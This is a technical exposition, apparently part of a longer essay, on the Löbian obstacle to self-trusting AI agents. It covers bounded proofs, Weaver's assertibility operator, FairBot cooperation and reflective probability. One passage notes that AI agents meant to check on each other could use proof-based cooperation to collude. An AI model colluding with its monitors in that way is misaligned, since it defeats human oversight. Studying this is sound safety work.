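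Łełyk and Walsh cite a result of Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh that comes close to settling how much trust is possible in an infinite series of theories. A theory is 2-consistent if it is right whenever it proves a statement of the form "there is an x such that for every y, ...", where the rest is something a program can check. No program can list an infinite series of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. A theory is 1-consistent, which is a slightly weaker property, if it is right whenever it proves that some search will succeed. Such a series does exist for 1-consistency.

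One proof of the negative result uses the button. Agent n reasons with the nth theory and presses the button unless that theory proves that a later agent will press it. "Some agent presses the button" then means that there is an agent x such that no number y codes a proof in x's theory that a later agent will press it, which is a statement of the form in question. If each theory proves that the next is right about such statements, then each theory proves that a later agent will press the button, so no agent presses it. None of the theories is 2-consistent, because every one of them proves that some agent presses the button.

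Łełyk and Walsh show that some series too complicated for any program to list can do better, depending on how one describes the series in arithmetic. An agent can't use such a series, because it needs a program that tells it which theory its successor will use. They also remark that the known descending series generally rely on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks. Fallenstein's does too, since each of her agents relies on an axiom about proofs in ZFC that is unrelated to the agent's task. Her series shows that proof-based agents can keep handing over to successors forever, but there is no other reason to choose this axiom.

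### Weaver's assertibility operator

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, changes the condition under which an agent may act, without changing the power of its proof system. He starts with a machine that may take some action once it has verified a sentence A. If an assistant that reasons in the same system reports that it has proved A, the machine must fetch the proof and check every line before acting, even though the outcome is already known. The same problem can arise without an assistant, for example if the machine has a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A is astronomically long.

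Letting the machine act on "A is provable" wherever it may act on A covers both cases, but others remain. The machine might prove "A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. Or it might prove that A(n) has a proof for every number n, but be unable to prove that A(n) is true for every n.

Weaver therefore adds a predicate ■, where ■A means that A is "assertible": there is a perfect justification for asserting it. His axioms include A → ■A and a rule that if A(n) is assertible for every n, then so is the statement that A(n) holds for every n. He deliberately leaves out ■A → A, and does not assume that every sentence involving ■ is either true or false.

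The liar paradox shows why he has to. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬■L. If L were true, ■L would follow from the axiom A → ■A, and ¬■L would follow from the equivalence, so L is false. If ■L → L were also an axiom, the falsity of L would imply ¬■L, which is equivalent to L, so L would be both true and false. Without that axiom, the argument shows only that L is false, and no contradiction follows.

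Weaver's system, given one more axiom stating that the other axioms are assertible, proves in a single sentence that all its own theorems are assertible. It also proves that its consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Löb's theorem, because the system cannot infer A from ■A. Weaver then adds the "box rule", by which an agent that may act on A may also act on ■A. The machine can now act on its assistant's report, on its own short proof that a long proof exists, and in the two remaining cases. This is safe if the arithmetical axioms are sound, since Weaver proves that the system then never shows a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible. But the designers have that proof, while the agent acts as if ■A implied A without being able to prove that it does.

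Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the first agent has to vouch for all the successor's decisions together. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem where possible. The second agent could be a theorem-proving assistant that never acts, or a self-modifying machine could be barred from rewriting certain parts of its program. If the successor must act, he offers a construction with an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each greater than the next by 1. Agent i acts if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over, written as κᵢ copies of ■ in front of the goal. When the second agent has a proof with κ₂ copies, the first agent can add one more ■, because whatever is provable is assertible, and this gives the κ₁ copies its own rule requires. All the agents use the same system and have effectively the same standard.

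Natural numbers cannot fill this series, because going down by 1 at each step would eventually bring them to 0. The axioms are still consistent, since any finite number of them can be satisfied by starting the series at a high enough number. Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard and thinks the problem as then posed is unlikely to have a standard one. The construction also appears to give the wrong answer about the button. Activating the next agent counts as an action, and every agent is allowed to do it, so they could go on activating one another forever while the goal remained "assertible" at every stage.

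### Can the agent believe in its logic from outside?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that an agent should trust its own reasoning without first proving it sound, as people do, and that the obstacle comes from looking for this trust inside the logic. Soundness depends on what the symbols refer to, which the rules of a logic don't determine. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling will sometimes reach false conclusions about a game, however carefully it reasons. On this view, an agent that uses a logic L believes that L's conclusions will turn out true, but this belief is not an axiom of L. The agent holds it with less than certainty, tests it against experience and revises it when it fails. The belief covers proofs in L from any source, including a successor, and the essay concludes that this "immediately dissolves" the obstacle.

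A commenter asked what the agent would do differently if it believed that L is sound. If the belief doesn't affect its decisions, it acts as before and still can't approve its successor. If the belief does affect them, the agent is in effect using a stronger system L′, which consists of L and the belief. It can then approve a successor that relies on L alone, but not one that also relies on the belief, so it still can't trust an agent like itself. If it instead believed that L *and this very belief* were sound, it could trust such an agent, but its system would be inconsistent.

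The essay's author replied that the successor doesn't need the belief, since its job is to produce proofs in L. That is right for an assistant, and for a successor that never has to approve another one. But if the successor later wants to approve its own successor in the same way, it must believe that L is sound and act on this belief, and the first agent can't vouch for conclusions reached in that way. The belief therefore allows only one replacement, just as one more level of soundness would.

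The designers could instead write the trust into the agent's rule of action, as Weaver does for single actions, and permit it to build any agent with the same rule. No theorem prevents this, and the agent wouldn't have to prove anything about its successor. This might work well for the water tank. But with the button, an agent that always has permission to build a copy of itself can do so forever, and it has no way to notice that this achieves nothing. The essay's suggestion that the agent test its belief and revise it is more promising, but an agent that does this weighs evidence and no longer insists on proof.

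### How real proof checkers deal with the second theorem

Mathematicians and engineers use proof checkers to verify formal proofs, and several groups have used a checker to verify itself. Under the second incompleteness theorem, a checker can't prove that its own logic is consistent unless that logic is inconsistent. But it can still prove that its program follows the rules of that logic, which is useful because programming mistakes cause real problems.

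In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used HOL Light, a proof checker for higher-order logic with a core of about 400 lines, to verify a model of itself. HOL Light could prove that its logic is consistent if the axiom of infinity is removed from that logic. To prove the full logic consistent, Harrison had to add an axiom that a larger universe of sets exists. In both cases, the system used for the proof was stronger than the system it proved consistent. Harrison's model of the program was detailed but left out the rules for definitions. Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues went much further with *Candle* (2022), a version of HOL Light that they verified down to the machine code. They proved that every theorem it produces is valid in higher-order logic, given a suitable universe of sets.

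The MetaCoq project did something similar for Coq, a checker renamed Rocq in 2025. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. They wrote a new type checker, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, and proved in Coq that it accepts only what Coq's rules allow. The proof assumes normalisation, meaning that every well-formed term reduces to a final form after finitely many steps. If Coq is consistent, it can't prove this about itself, because normalisation implies consistency. A version published in 2025 also proves that the checker accepts everything the rules allow, but it still assumes normalisation and leaves out some features of Coq, such as modules.

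Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) is a checker for the proof language Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official checker, which is written in C++. Carneiro had begun to prove that it implements Lean's rules correctly, but had not finished when he published the paper. Even with a complete proof, one would still have to assume that the rules are consistent. He had shown earlier that they are consistent if ZFC with added axioms for certain very large sets is consistent.

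An agent that wants to replace its own proof checker with a faster one could use the same method. It could prove in T that the new program accepts only valid proofs in T, without assuming that T is sound. That would be valuable because a bug in the new checker could let through any conclusion. But to rely on proofs it has not yet seen, the agent also needs to believe that what T proves is true. Users of HOL Light, Coq and Lean believe this about their systems partly because they find the axioms plausible and partly because long use has revealed repairable bugs but no contradiction in the logic itself. An agent that acts only on proofs can't use this kind of evidence.

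## Does a limit on proof length remove the obstacle?

The Löbian obstacle arose because the agent had to trust proofs in T of any length. Real machines only read fairly short proofs, so a designer could limit the successor to proofs of at most n symbols, and the agent would have to trust only those. The formula □[n]φ means that φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols, and Con(n), defined as ¬□[n]⊥, means that no proof of a contradiction is that short. If T is consistent, it cannot prove that Con(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. But it does prove Con(n) for each particular n, since only finitely many strings have at most n symbols and a proof in T can check them one at a time.

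This is enough for an agent to approve a successor that uses the same theory. Suppose the successor opens the valve on the water tank only if it finds a proof, at most a million symbols long, that the tank will not overflow in the coming year. Suppose also that calculating the water level in T takes 1,000 symbols for each minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so any overflow could be proved in T in about 526 million symbols. As in the descending series of theories, this would contradict the successor's proof, and the two proofs together would take about 527 million symbols. An agent that has proved Con(527 million) can therefore conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe for the year. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the agent has assumed nothing about longer proofs.

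But the agent's trust covers only that year. An overflow in a thousand years would take about a thousand times as many symbols to demonstrate, and an agent whose goal is that the tank never overflows would again have to trust proofs of every length.

### What a proof of Con(n) costs

T can't prove Con(1,000,000) by checking every string, because even with an alphabet of two symbols, the number of strings has about 301,000 digits. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether T has proofs of Con(n) of polynomial length, meaning at most some fixed power of n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews Pudlák's proof from the 1980s that many theories, including PA and ZF, have such proofs. By Tarski's theorem, T cannot define truth for all the sentences of its language, but it can define truth for sentences up to any given complexity. A proof of n symbols contains only sentences that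 fit into n symbols, so T can prove that the axioms among them are true and that each step preserves truth. T can therefore prove that no such proof ends in 0 = 1. As n grows, the definition of truth gets longer, which makes the proof of Con(n) longer too.

Friedman had already shown that these proofs can't be very short. *Goedel's Second* (Friedman 2017) gives a version of the argument. Let E(m) be the number of symbols needed to verify in T that a given proof of m symbols is valid. Choose m so that E(m) is a little less than n, and let A be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "A has no proof of at most m symbols". If A had such a proof, verifying it in T would take E(m) symbols and would refute A, which would give a proof of a contradiction in about n symbols. So Con(n) implies A, and this implication has a very short proof in T. A proof of Con(n) much shorter than m would therefore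 give a proof of A with at most m symbols, which is impossible if T is consistent.

The shortest proof of Con(n) thus has at least about m symbols. If the work of verifying a proof grows as the square of its length, m is √n, but Friedman now thinks the work grows little faster than the length itself, which would bring m close to n. His 1979 estimate of m was the fourth root of n because he used the squaring step twice. Pudlák proved a lower bound of n/(log n)² for proof systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object once it has shown that one exists. For such systems he also proved an upper bound proportional to n, provided T has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences.

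These bounds leave out constant factors. Setting the factors to 1 gives the following lengths in symbols.

| Longest proof to be trusted (n) | Binary digits in n | √n | n/(log₂ n)² | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1 million |
| 527 million | 29 | 23,000 | 630,000 | 527 million |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 1 million | 630 million | 1 trillion |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,001 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 10²⁹⁵ | 10³⁰¹ |

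For the water tank, the agent would need a proof of between 630,000 and 527 million symbols. Even the longest of these would take up only about half a gigabyte, and it would cover all the successor's decisions for the year in advance. If the successor decided once a minute, its own proofs could add up to 526 billion symbols over the year. The constant factors could make the agent's actual proof much longer, and Friedman calls the hard numbers for realistic systems "rather unclear".

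The last row comes from an online discussion about whether PA might prove a contradiction in fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Urquhart (2018) contributed Pudlák's lower bound to that discussion in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*. The statement that there is no such contradiction takes a few pages to write in PA, but a proof of 10²⁹⁵ symbols would not fit into the observable universe.

An agent that uses a stronger theory, one that proves T consistent, needs much shorter proofs of Con(n). It proves once that Con(n) holds for every n, and then only has to write down the particular n, which takes 40 binary digits for a trillion. If T proved its own consistency, it would have equally short proofs of each Con(n), which the lower bound rules out. Pudlák points out that this gives another proof of Gödel's second theorem.

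### One proof for every limit

*Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) shows that a program can write out a T-proof of Con(n) for any given n in polynomial time, and that even a weak theory of arithmetic proves that the program always succeeds. So T proves that, for every n, T proves Con(n). But a designer who wants a single proof covering every n needs T to prove "for every n, Con(n)". Getting from the first statement to the second would again require the soundness schema, which says that whatever T proves is true.

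Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, the journal version of his 2016 paper, showed that the same thing happens with statements other than consistency. Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If

T ⊢ for every k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k̂ such that

T ⊢ for every k > k̂, p(k).

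"Fast enough" means that for every constant C, f(k) is eventually greater than E(C log k), where E is again the work needed to verify a proof of a given length. If that work grows as the square of the proof's length, (log k)³ grows fast enough, so the theorem covers even proofs that are not much longer than the numeral for k. If p(k) doesn't depend on k, the assumption is □φ → φ and the result is Löb's theorem.

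The proof follows Löb's, but also keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The following argument then works in T.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ(k) that is equivalent to □[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k), with one proof of the equivalence for all k.
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Adding the equivalence turns it into a proof of □[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k). This takes about log k extra symbols, since the proof has to mention k.
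3. T can also verify the supposed proof, which gives a proof of □[g(k)] ψ(k) in at most E(g(k)) symbols.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give a proof of p(k). For large k it has fewer than f(k) symbols, so p(k) is true by the assumption.
5. This shows that □[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k, which by step 1 means that ψ(k) holds for all large k.
6. Steps 1 to 5 form a single proof of fixed length. To get a proof of ψ(k) for a particular k, T only has to insert k, which takes about log k symbols. For large k the result has fewer than g(k) symbols, so □[g(k)] ψ(k) is true, and by step 5 so is p(k).

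Step 6 needs a single proof of the assumption that covers every k. For one fixed sentence φ and one fixed n, a consistent T always proves □[n]φ → φ, because it either proves φ or can check that no proof of φ is that short. An agent can therefore justify trust for one limit at a time. But suppose it could prove, for all k at once, that whatever T proves in k symbols about the next k minutes is true. Let p(k) be "no possible action makes the tank overflow within k minutes". T would then prove p(k) for every large k, however dangerous some of the actions were. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a blog post about the theorem, Critch concludes that infinite resources are "not to blame" for the strange results of Löb's theorem.

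### Programs that cooperate by proof

Some of these results are useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself, but such a program defects if the other's code has even one extra space. Critch's FairBotₖ instead searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBotₖ by defecting while it cooperates.

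Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other does. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this implication for every k at once from the program's code. Critch's theorem with f(k) = k then gives a k̂ such that p(k) is true for every k greater than k̂. Each copy finds a finite proof, so neither has to reason endlessly about the other's reasoning.

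The agent that faced the Löbian obstacle wanted □φ → φ for every action. FairBotₖ is built so that the implication is true for one statement about its own behaviour, and that statement then follows by Löb's theorem. Other programs built this way do worse. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe CUPOD(k), which cooperates *unless* it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other when k is large, by the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates", even though the program sounds more generous than FairBotₖ. Against an opponent that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates because no proof of the defection fits into ten symbols, while CUPOD(10⁹) finds a proof and defects.

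Critch proves that two different programs with different limits on proof length also cooperate, provided that the limits are large enough and each program will act on longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

In the theorem, k̂ is an ordinary number that depends on the lengths of actual proofs. This answers an objection in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (Stevens, 2016) that k̂ might be nonstandard, meaning larger than every ordinary number, in which case no real program would ever reach cooperation. T must be able to prove that f(k) is large enough from k̂ on, but this is easy for f(k) = k and a polynomial E. Still, k̂ might be too large for any real computer. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit value as an open problem, and suggests starting with two simple programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

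Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked the theory of such programs in Lean (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). Their version of the bounded theorem assumes only that the computation needed to verify a proof is polynomial in the proof's length. They study this kind of cooperation partly because AI agents that are supposed to check on each other might use it to collude.

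The Alignment Forum post *some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb* shows that programs can also cooperate by proof without Löb's theorem. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B "the second program cooperates". The first cooperates if and only if it can prove A → B, and the second cooperates if it can prove A. If the first cooperates, it has a proof of A → B, and the second can verify that proof, infer A and cooperate too. This reasoning is itself a proof of A → B, so the first program finds it and cooperates, and so does the second. The post notes a flaw in this design. The second program must know that the first cooperates only if it can prove A → B.

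### Later successors and stronger theories

An agent that reasons in a theory T and wants a successor with a *stronger* theory S has to prove in T that S yields no contradiction within n symbols. Pudlák conjectures that if S proves T consistent, no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest such proofs. Proving this would be extremely hard, because it would also settle a major open question in computer science by showing that P ≠ NP. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that if T is a weak system and S is PA, a conjecture of this kind would mean that a proof in T rules out only contradictions much shorter than itself. Some stronger theories need only polynomial-length proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA has such proofs for PA plus "slow consistency", a weakened consistency statement that PA cannot prove. But the theories that would add most to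 what a successor can prove probably require the longest proofs.

Replacing the successor with another agent that uses T can also be difficult. The successor may use at most a million symbols in any proof, including a proof that its replacement is safe. If Con(n) takes n symbols to prove, the successor can prove at most Con(1 million). Proofs about water levels take 1,000 symbols for each minute they cover, so a million symbols cover less than 17 hours, and the successor could approve a replacement only near the end of the year. A higher limit would let it approve one earlier, but the first agent would also have to vouch for the longer proofs.

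Pudlák's lower bound allows a much better outcome. If proving Con(n) takes only n/(log₂ n)² symbols, a million symbols are enough to prove Con(880 million), which covers the whole year. Each agent could then approve another with the same limit until the year is over. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on the exact rules of the proof system. Friedman says that such details make no difference to Gödel's original theorem but are of "paramount importance" for the finite version. Under either estimate, the agents can vouch for the tank only until the end of the year, and a longer term would need a longer initial proof.

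## Does reasoning in probabilities escape Löb's theorem?

A limit on proof length let the agent trust its successor for a limited time. It might do better if it accepted a successor that is very probably right instead of requiring proof. The agents of Fallenstein and Soares already assigned probabilities to events in the world, but they needed a proof about those probabilities before they acted. An agent can also assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Someone who has never calculated the trillionth digit of π might assign a 10 percent probability to its being a 7, even though the definition of π determines the digit. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

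A commenter on the LessWrong post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* suggested that even a tiny chance of error in the theorem prover would ruin the Löbian argument. The reply was that nobody yet knew how to reason about logical statements with probabilities, so it was uncertain whether the classical results would carry over. Some of those results do carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but Löb's theorem does not.

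### Löb's proof with a margin of error

In 2013, Armstrong went through Löb's proof with "A is provable" replaced by "A has probability at least 1 − a", where a is a small margin. Let P(A) be the probability a system assigns to A, and suppose the system can reason about P. The three derivability conditions then become the following, where the margins b and c can be any positive numbers.

- (D1) If the system proves A, then it proves P(A) ≥ 1 − c.
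- (D2) The system proves that if P(A) ≥ 1 − a, then the sentence "P(A) ≥ 1 − a − b" has probability at least 1 − c.
- (D3) The system proves that if P(A → B) ≥ 1 − a and P(A) ≥ 1 − b, then P(B) ≥ 1 − a − b.

The extra margin b in D2 means that the system's estimates of its own probabilities are only approximate, although the error can be arbitrarily small.

Suppose the system proves "if P(Q) ≥ 0.9, then Q" for some sentence Q. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q". The system can now carry out Löb's argument.

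1. Suppose P(L) ≥ 0.96.
2. By D2, the sentence "P(L) ≥ 0.95" has a probability as close to 1 as we like.
3. L and "P(L) ≥ 0.95" together imply Q. By D1 and D3, P(Q) is therefore at least 0.96 minus a tiny amount, which is more than 0.9.
4. By the assumption about Q, Q is true.

This proves that if P(L) ≥ 0.96, then Q. But L states that Q is true if P(L) ≥ 0.95, and the argument doesn't cover values of P(L) from 0.95 up to 0.96. A smaller margin would lower 0.96 to 0.951 or 0.9501, but never to 0.95 itself. Löb's original proof has no such gap, so he could infer the self-referential sentence and then Q.

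Armstrong also gave a counterexample, which rules out any other proof of a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. Let F be the sentence 0 = 1. The system proves ¬F, so by D1 it proves P(¬F) ≥ 0.99. If it also proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves P(F) ≤ 0.01. It therefore proves "if P(F) ≥ 0.9, then F", because it can prove the condition false. The theorem would then let the system prove F, which it can also refute, so the theorem fails for every consistent system of this kind. The counterexample also shows that the margin b in D2 can't be zero, because Löb's proof would then work and prove F.

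For provability, the corresponding statement is □⊥ → ⊥, which no consistent system of the usual kind can prove. The derivability conditions allow a system to prove both a sentence and its negation, but a sentence and its negation can't both have high probability if their probabilities add up to 1. Reasoning in probabilities therefore escapes Löb's theorem largely because of this assumption.

A form of the second incompleteness theorem still applies to reasoning in probabilities. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) studies probabilities of sentences that may themselves mention probability. In its basic system, every provable sentence gets probability 1. But no consistent extension of that system can prove the general statement that everything the extension proves has probability 1. The extension also proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so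 if it could prove the general statement, it could conclude that it does not prove 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin. This assumes that a P with the required properties exists.

### A probability assignment that describes itself

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved in 2013 that a reasoner can assign coherent probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities and be right about them to within any margin of error, however small. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to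 its sentences.

Let ℙ be the actual assignment of probabilities to sentences, and let P be the symbol for it in the language. ℙ must be coherent, meaning that a total weight of 1 can be distributed over models so that, for every sentence φ, ℙ(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. A model here is a complete description of how things might be that satisfies the axioms of logic and of a chosen theory such as ZFC. Every theorem therefore has probability 1 and every contradiction has probability 0.

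Coherence alone doesn't make the symbol P describe ℙ. For example, ℙ could give φ probability 1 and also be certain that P(φ) is not 1. The reflection principle excludes this. For every sentence φ, including those that mention P, and all fractions a and b,

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

If ℙ assigns φ probability 0.62, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(φ) lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and to the claim that P(φ) lies between 0.6199 and 0.6201. It may assign a lower probability to the claim that P(φ) is exactly 0.62.

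*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the paper, explains that the principle goes in only one direction because a two-way version would be contradictory. Under the two-way version, ℙ(φ) would lie between a and b exactly when ℙ assigned probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) does. Take a sentence G equivalent to P(G) < 1. If ℙ(G) were below 1, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P(G) < 1, and therefore to G, so ℙ(G) would be 1. If ℙ(G) were 1, ℙ would also assign probability 1 to P(G) < 1, so ℙ(G) would be below 1.

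Yudkowsky's example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* is the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," which is equivalent to P(W) < 0.3. If ℙ(W) were 0.29, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P(W) < 0.3, so ℙ(W) would have to be 1. If ℙ(W) were 0.31, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P(W) > 0.3, so ℙ(W) would have to be 0. Only ℙ(W) = 0.3 avoids such a contradiction. ℙ then assigns probability 1 to P(W) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but this doesn't determine whether P(W) is below 0.3. ℙ assigns probability 0.3 to P(W) being slightly below 0.3, which matches the probability of W.

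The same example helps to explain why a suitable ℙ exists for all sentences at once. For any guess x at the probability of W, consider the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the guess being within every positive margin of x. If x is below 0.3, they give W probability 1. If x is above 0.3, they give it 0. If x is exactly 0.3, the margins don't settle whether W is true, so the assignments can give it any probability from 0 to 1. On a graph, the resulting probability stays at 1 until x reaches 0.3, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. The vertical part crosses the diagonal, where the guess and the resulting probability agree. If the assignments had to give probability 1 to the guess being exactly x, they would give W probability 0 at x = 0.3, and the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

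The proof applies the same idea to assignments that give a probability to every sentence of the language. It associates each coherent assignment with the set of coherent assignments that describe it correctly to within any margin of error. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result about maps from points to sets, guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, and that assignment satisfies the reflection principle.

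### What the small error costs

ℙ's errors about itself are smaller than any positive fraction, but they can still make it certain of something false. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) tries to repeat Löb's argument with a sentence S equivalent to "if P(S) > 0, then P(Santa Claus exists) = 1". Suppose ℙ(Santa Claus exists) is below 1. By the reflection principle, ℙ is certain of this. If ℙ(S) were above 0, ℙ would be certain of that too, so it would have to give "P(Santa Claus exists) = 1" a probability above 0, despite being certain that it is false. So ℙ(S) is 0, and S is true because its condition is not met. Yet ℙ is certain that S is false, and therefore certain that P(S) is above 0, when it is actually 0.

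Giving up Löb's theorem also removes a guarantee of cooperation. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* recounts that Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. Löb's theorem shows that all such sentences are provable, and two copies of FairBot cooperate for the same reason. But if a sentence H is equivalent to P(H) > 0.9, the reflection principle permits ℙ(H) to be 0, 0.9 or 1. Similarly, if two copies of a program each cooperate only when they are more than 90 percent confident that the other will, confidence and distrust are both self-fulfilling, and the principle doesn't determine which will occur.

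ℙ also can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the reflection principle. Suppose it did, and also assigned probability 1 to the statement that its probabilities obey the usual laws. Together, these statements imply that the sentence G above is false. If P(G) were below 1, then by the reflection principle the statement that P(G) is below 1 would have probability 1. That statement is G, so P(G) would be 1, which is a contradiction. ℙ(G) would therefore have to be 0. But then, since ℙ does satisfy the reflection principle, it would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is below 1, which is G, so ℙ(G) would also have to be 1. The reflection principle is true of ℙ, but an agent that used ℙ could not fully rely on the principle.

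### Why no program can compute the probabilities

The fixed-point theorem shows that ℙ exists, but no program can calculate it, even to within 0.4. Suppose a program could estimate ℙ(φ) that closely for every sentence φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D equivalent to "the program's estimate for D is below 0.5". The program stops after finitely many steps, so the theory can prove what its estimate for D is. If the estimate is below 0.5, the theory proves D, so ℙ(D) is 1 and the estimate is off by more than 0.5. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the theory refutes D, so ℙ(D) is 0 and the estimate is off by at least 0.5.

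This argument doesn't use the reflection principle, and it applies to any coherent assignment for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that a computable probability distribution must even give the consistent outcomes a total probability of zero. The essay raises this as a possible argument against using logic at all, without fully accepting it. A reasoner that can't recognise all the consequences of its beliefs has to take some contradictory possibilities seriously.

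Yudkowsky wrote that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would require a computable version of the theory and an account of how a self-modifying agent would use it. Later work replaced ℙ with probabilities that a program calculates and keeps revising. But a hypothetical agent with access to ℙ still shows how much trust probabilities allow when computation is not the limit.

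### Trust above a threshold

In the water tank example, φ is again "opening the valve is good". The successor that controls the valve is now an exact copy of the agent, with the same ℙ, and it opens the valve if and only if P(φ) is at least 0.99. The agent estimates the probability that the successor opens the valve and φ is false.

If ℙ(φ) is below 0.99, the agent is certain that P(φ) is below 0.99 and so that the valve stays shut. If ℙ(φ) is 0.99 or more, the probability that φ is false is at most 1 percent. In both cases, the agent gives the bad outcome a probability of at most 1 percent. It can accept a copy that uses the same standard, which the proof-based agent could not do.

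The calculation works for any sentence and any threshold. For example, every statement of the form "if P(A) ≥ 0.9, then A" has a probability of at least 0.9. *Where does uncertainty come from* asks whether an algorithm could give more than 90 percent to every such statement about its own probabilities and still not have to believe A itself. ℙ nearly does this, since it gives every such statement at least 90 percent. If ℙ(A) is below 0.9, the statement gets 100 percent but gives A no support.

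The agent can't accept these statements outright. Suppose a system accepts "if P(A) ≥ 1 − b, then A" for every sentence A, and knows that any sentence it has proved has probability at least 1 − b. Let L be a sentence equivalent to P(L) < 1 − b.

1. If P(L) ≥ 1 − b, then L is true, by the trust the system has in its probabilities.
2. If P(L) ≥ 1 − b, then L is false, because of what L states.
3. So P(L) < 1 − b. This is what L states, so the system has proved L.
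4. Since the system has proved L, P(L) ≥ 1 − b, which contradicts line 3.

The contradiction arises at any threshold, even if the agent trusts only sentences with probability 1. This contradiction is a version of a paradox that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Cieśliński and colleagues describe the paradox as a conflict between two principles. Factivity is the principle that if A is true (or known, or certain), then A. Necessitation is the rule that whatever one can prove is true (or known, or certain). They keep Necessitation and reject Factivity for probability 1, because it seems natural to be certain of simple observations that could have turned out otherwise. Keeping Factivity would mean dropping Necessitation, and the agent might then prove a sentence and still doubt it.

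Armstrong's counterexample is compatible with this contradiction because he considered one sentence at a time. A probabilistic system can accept "if P(F) ≥ 0.9, then F" when F is a contradiction or any other sentence it knows to be improbable, but it can't accept the corresponding statement for every sentence. With b = 0.1, ℙ gives both L and the statement in line 1 a probability of exactly 0.9, so the argument fails at that line.

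A sensible agent wouldn't want full trust anyway. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99 percent probability of losing. Anyone who accepts every statement with a probability of at least 90 percent would accept that each ticket loses, and would be wrong about one of them. The contradiction therefore rules out a policy that is already unreasonable for sentences that don't involve self-reference.

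Graded trust has a similar limit when the successor makes many decisions. If each decision has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, at least one of 1,000 decisions may well go wrong. The successor could keep the total risk below 1 percent, however many decisions it makes, by raising its threshold each time. For example, it could accept a risk of 0.5 percent for the first decision and half as much for each one after that, but by the twentieth decision it can accept a risk of only about one in a hundred million. A different schedule could lower the risk more slowly, but the risk per decision would still have to approach zero.

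The valve calculation also covers only one named action. The Vingean principle requires a statement about all actions together, which the reflection principle doesn't supply. An exact copy with the same ℙ knows only what the agent knows, so if P(φ) is well above 0.99, the agent could open the valve itself. It is still unclear whether the agent can trust a successor that has learned more.

### Can beliefs about one's own beliefs be coherent?

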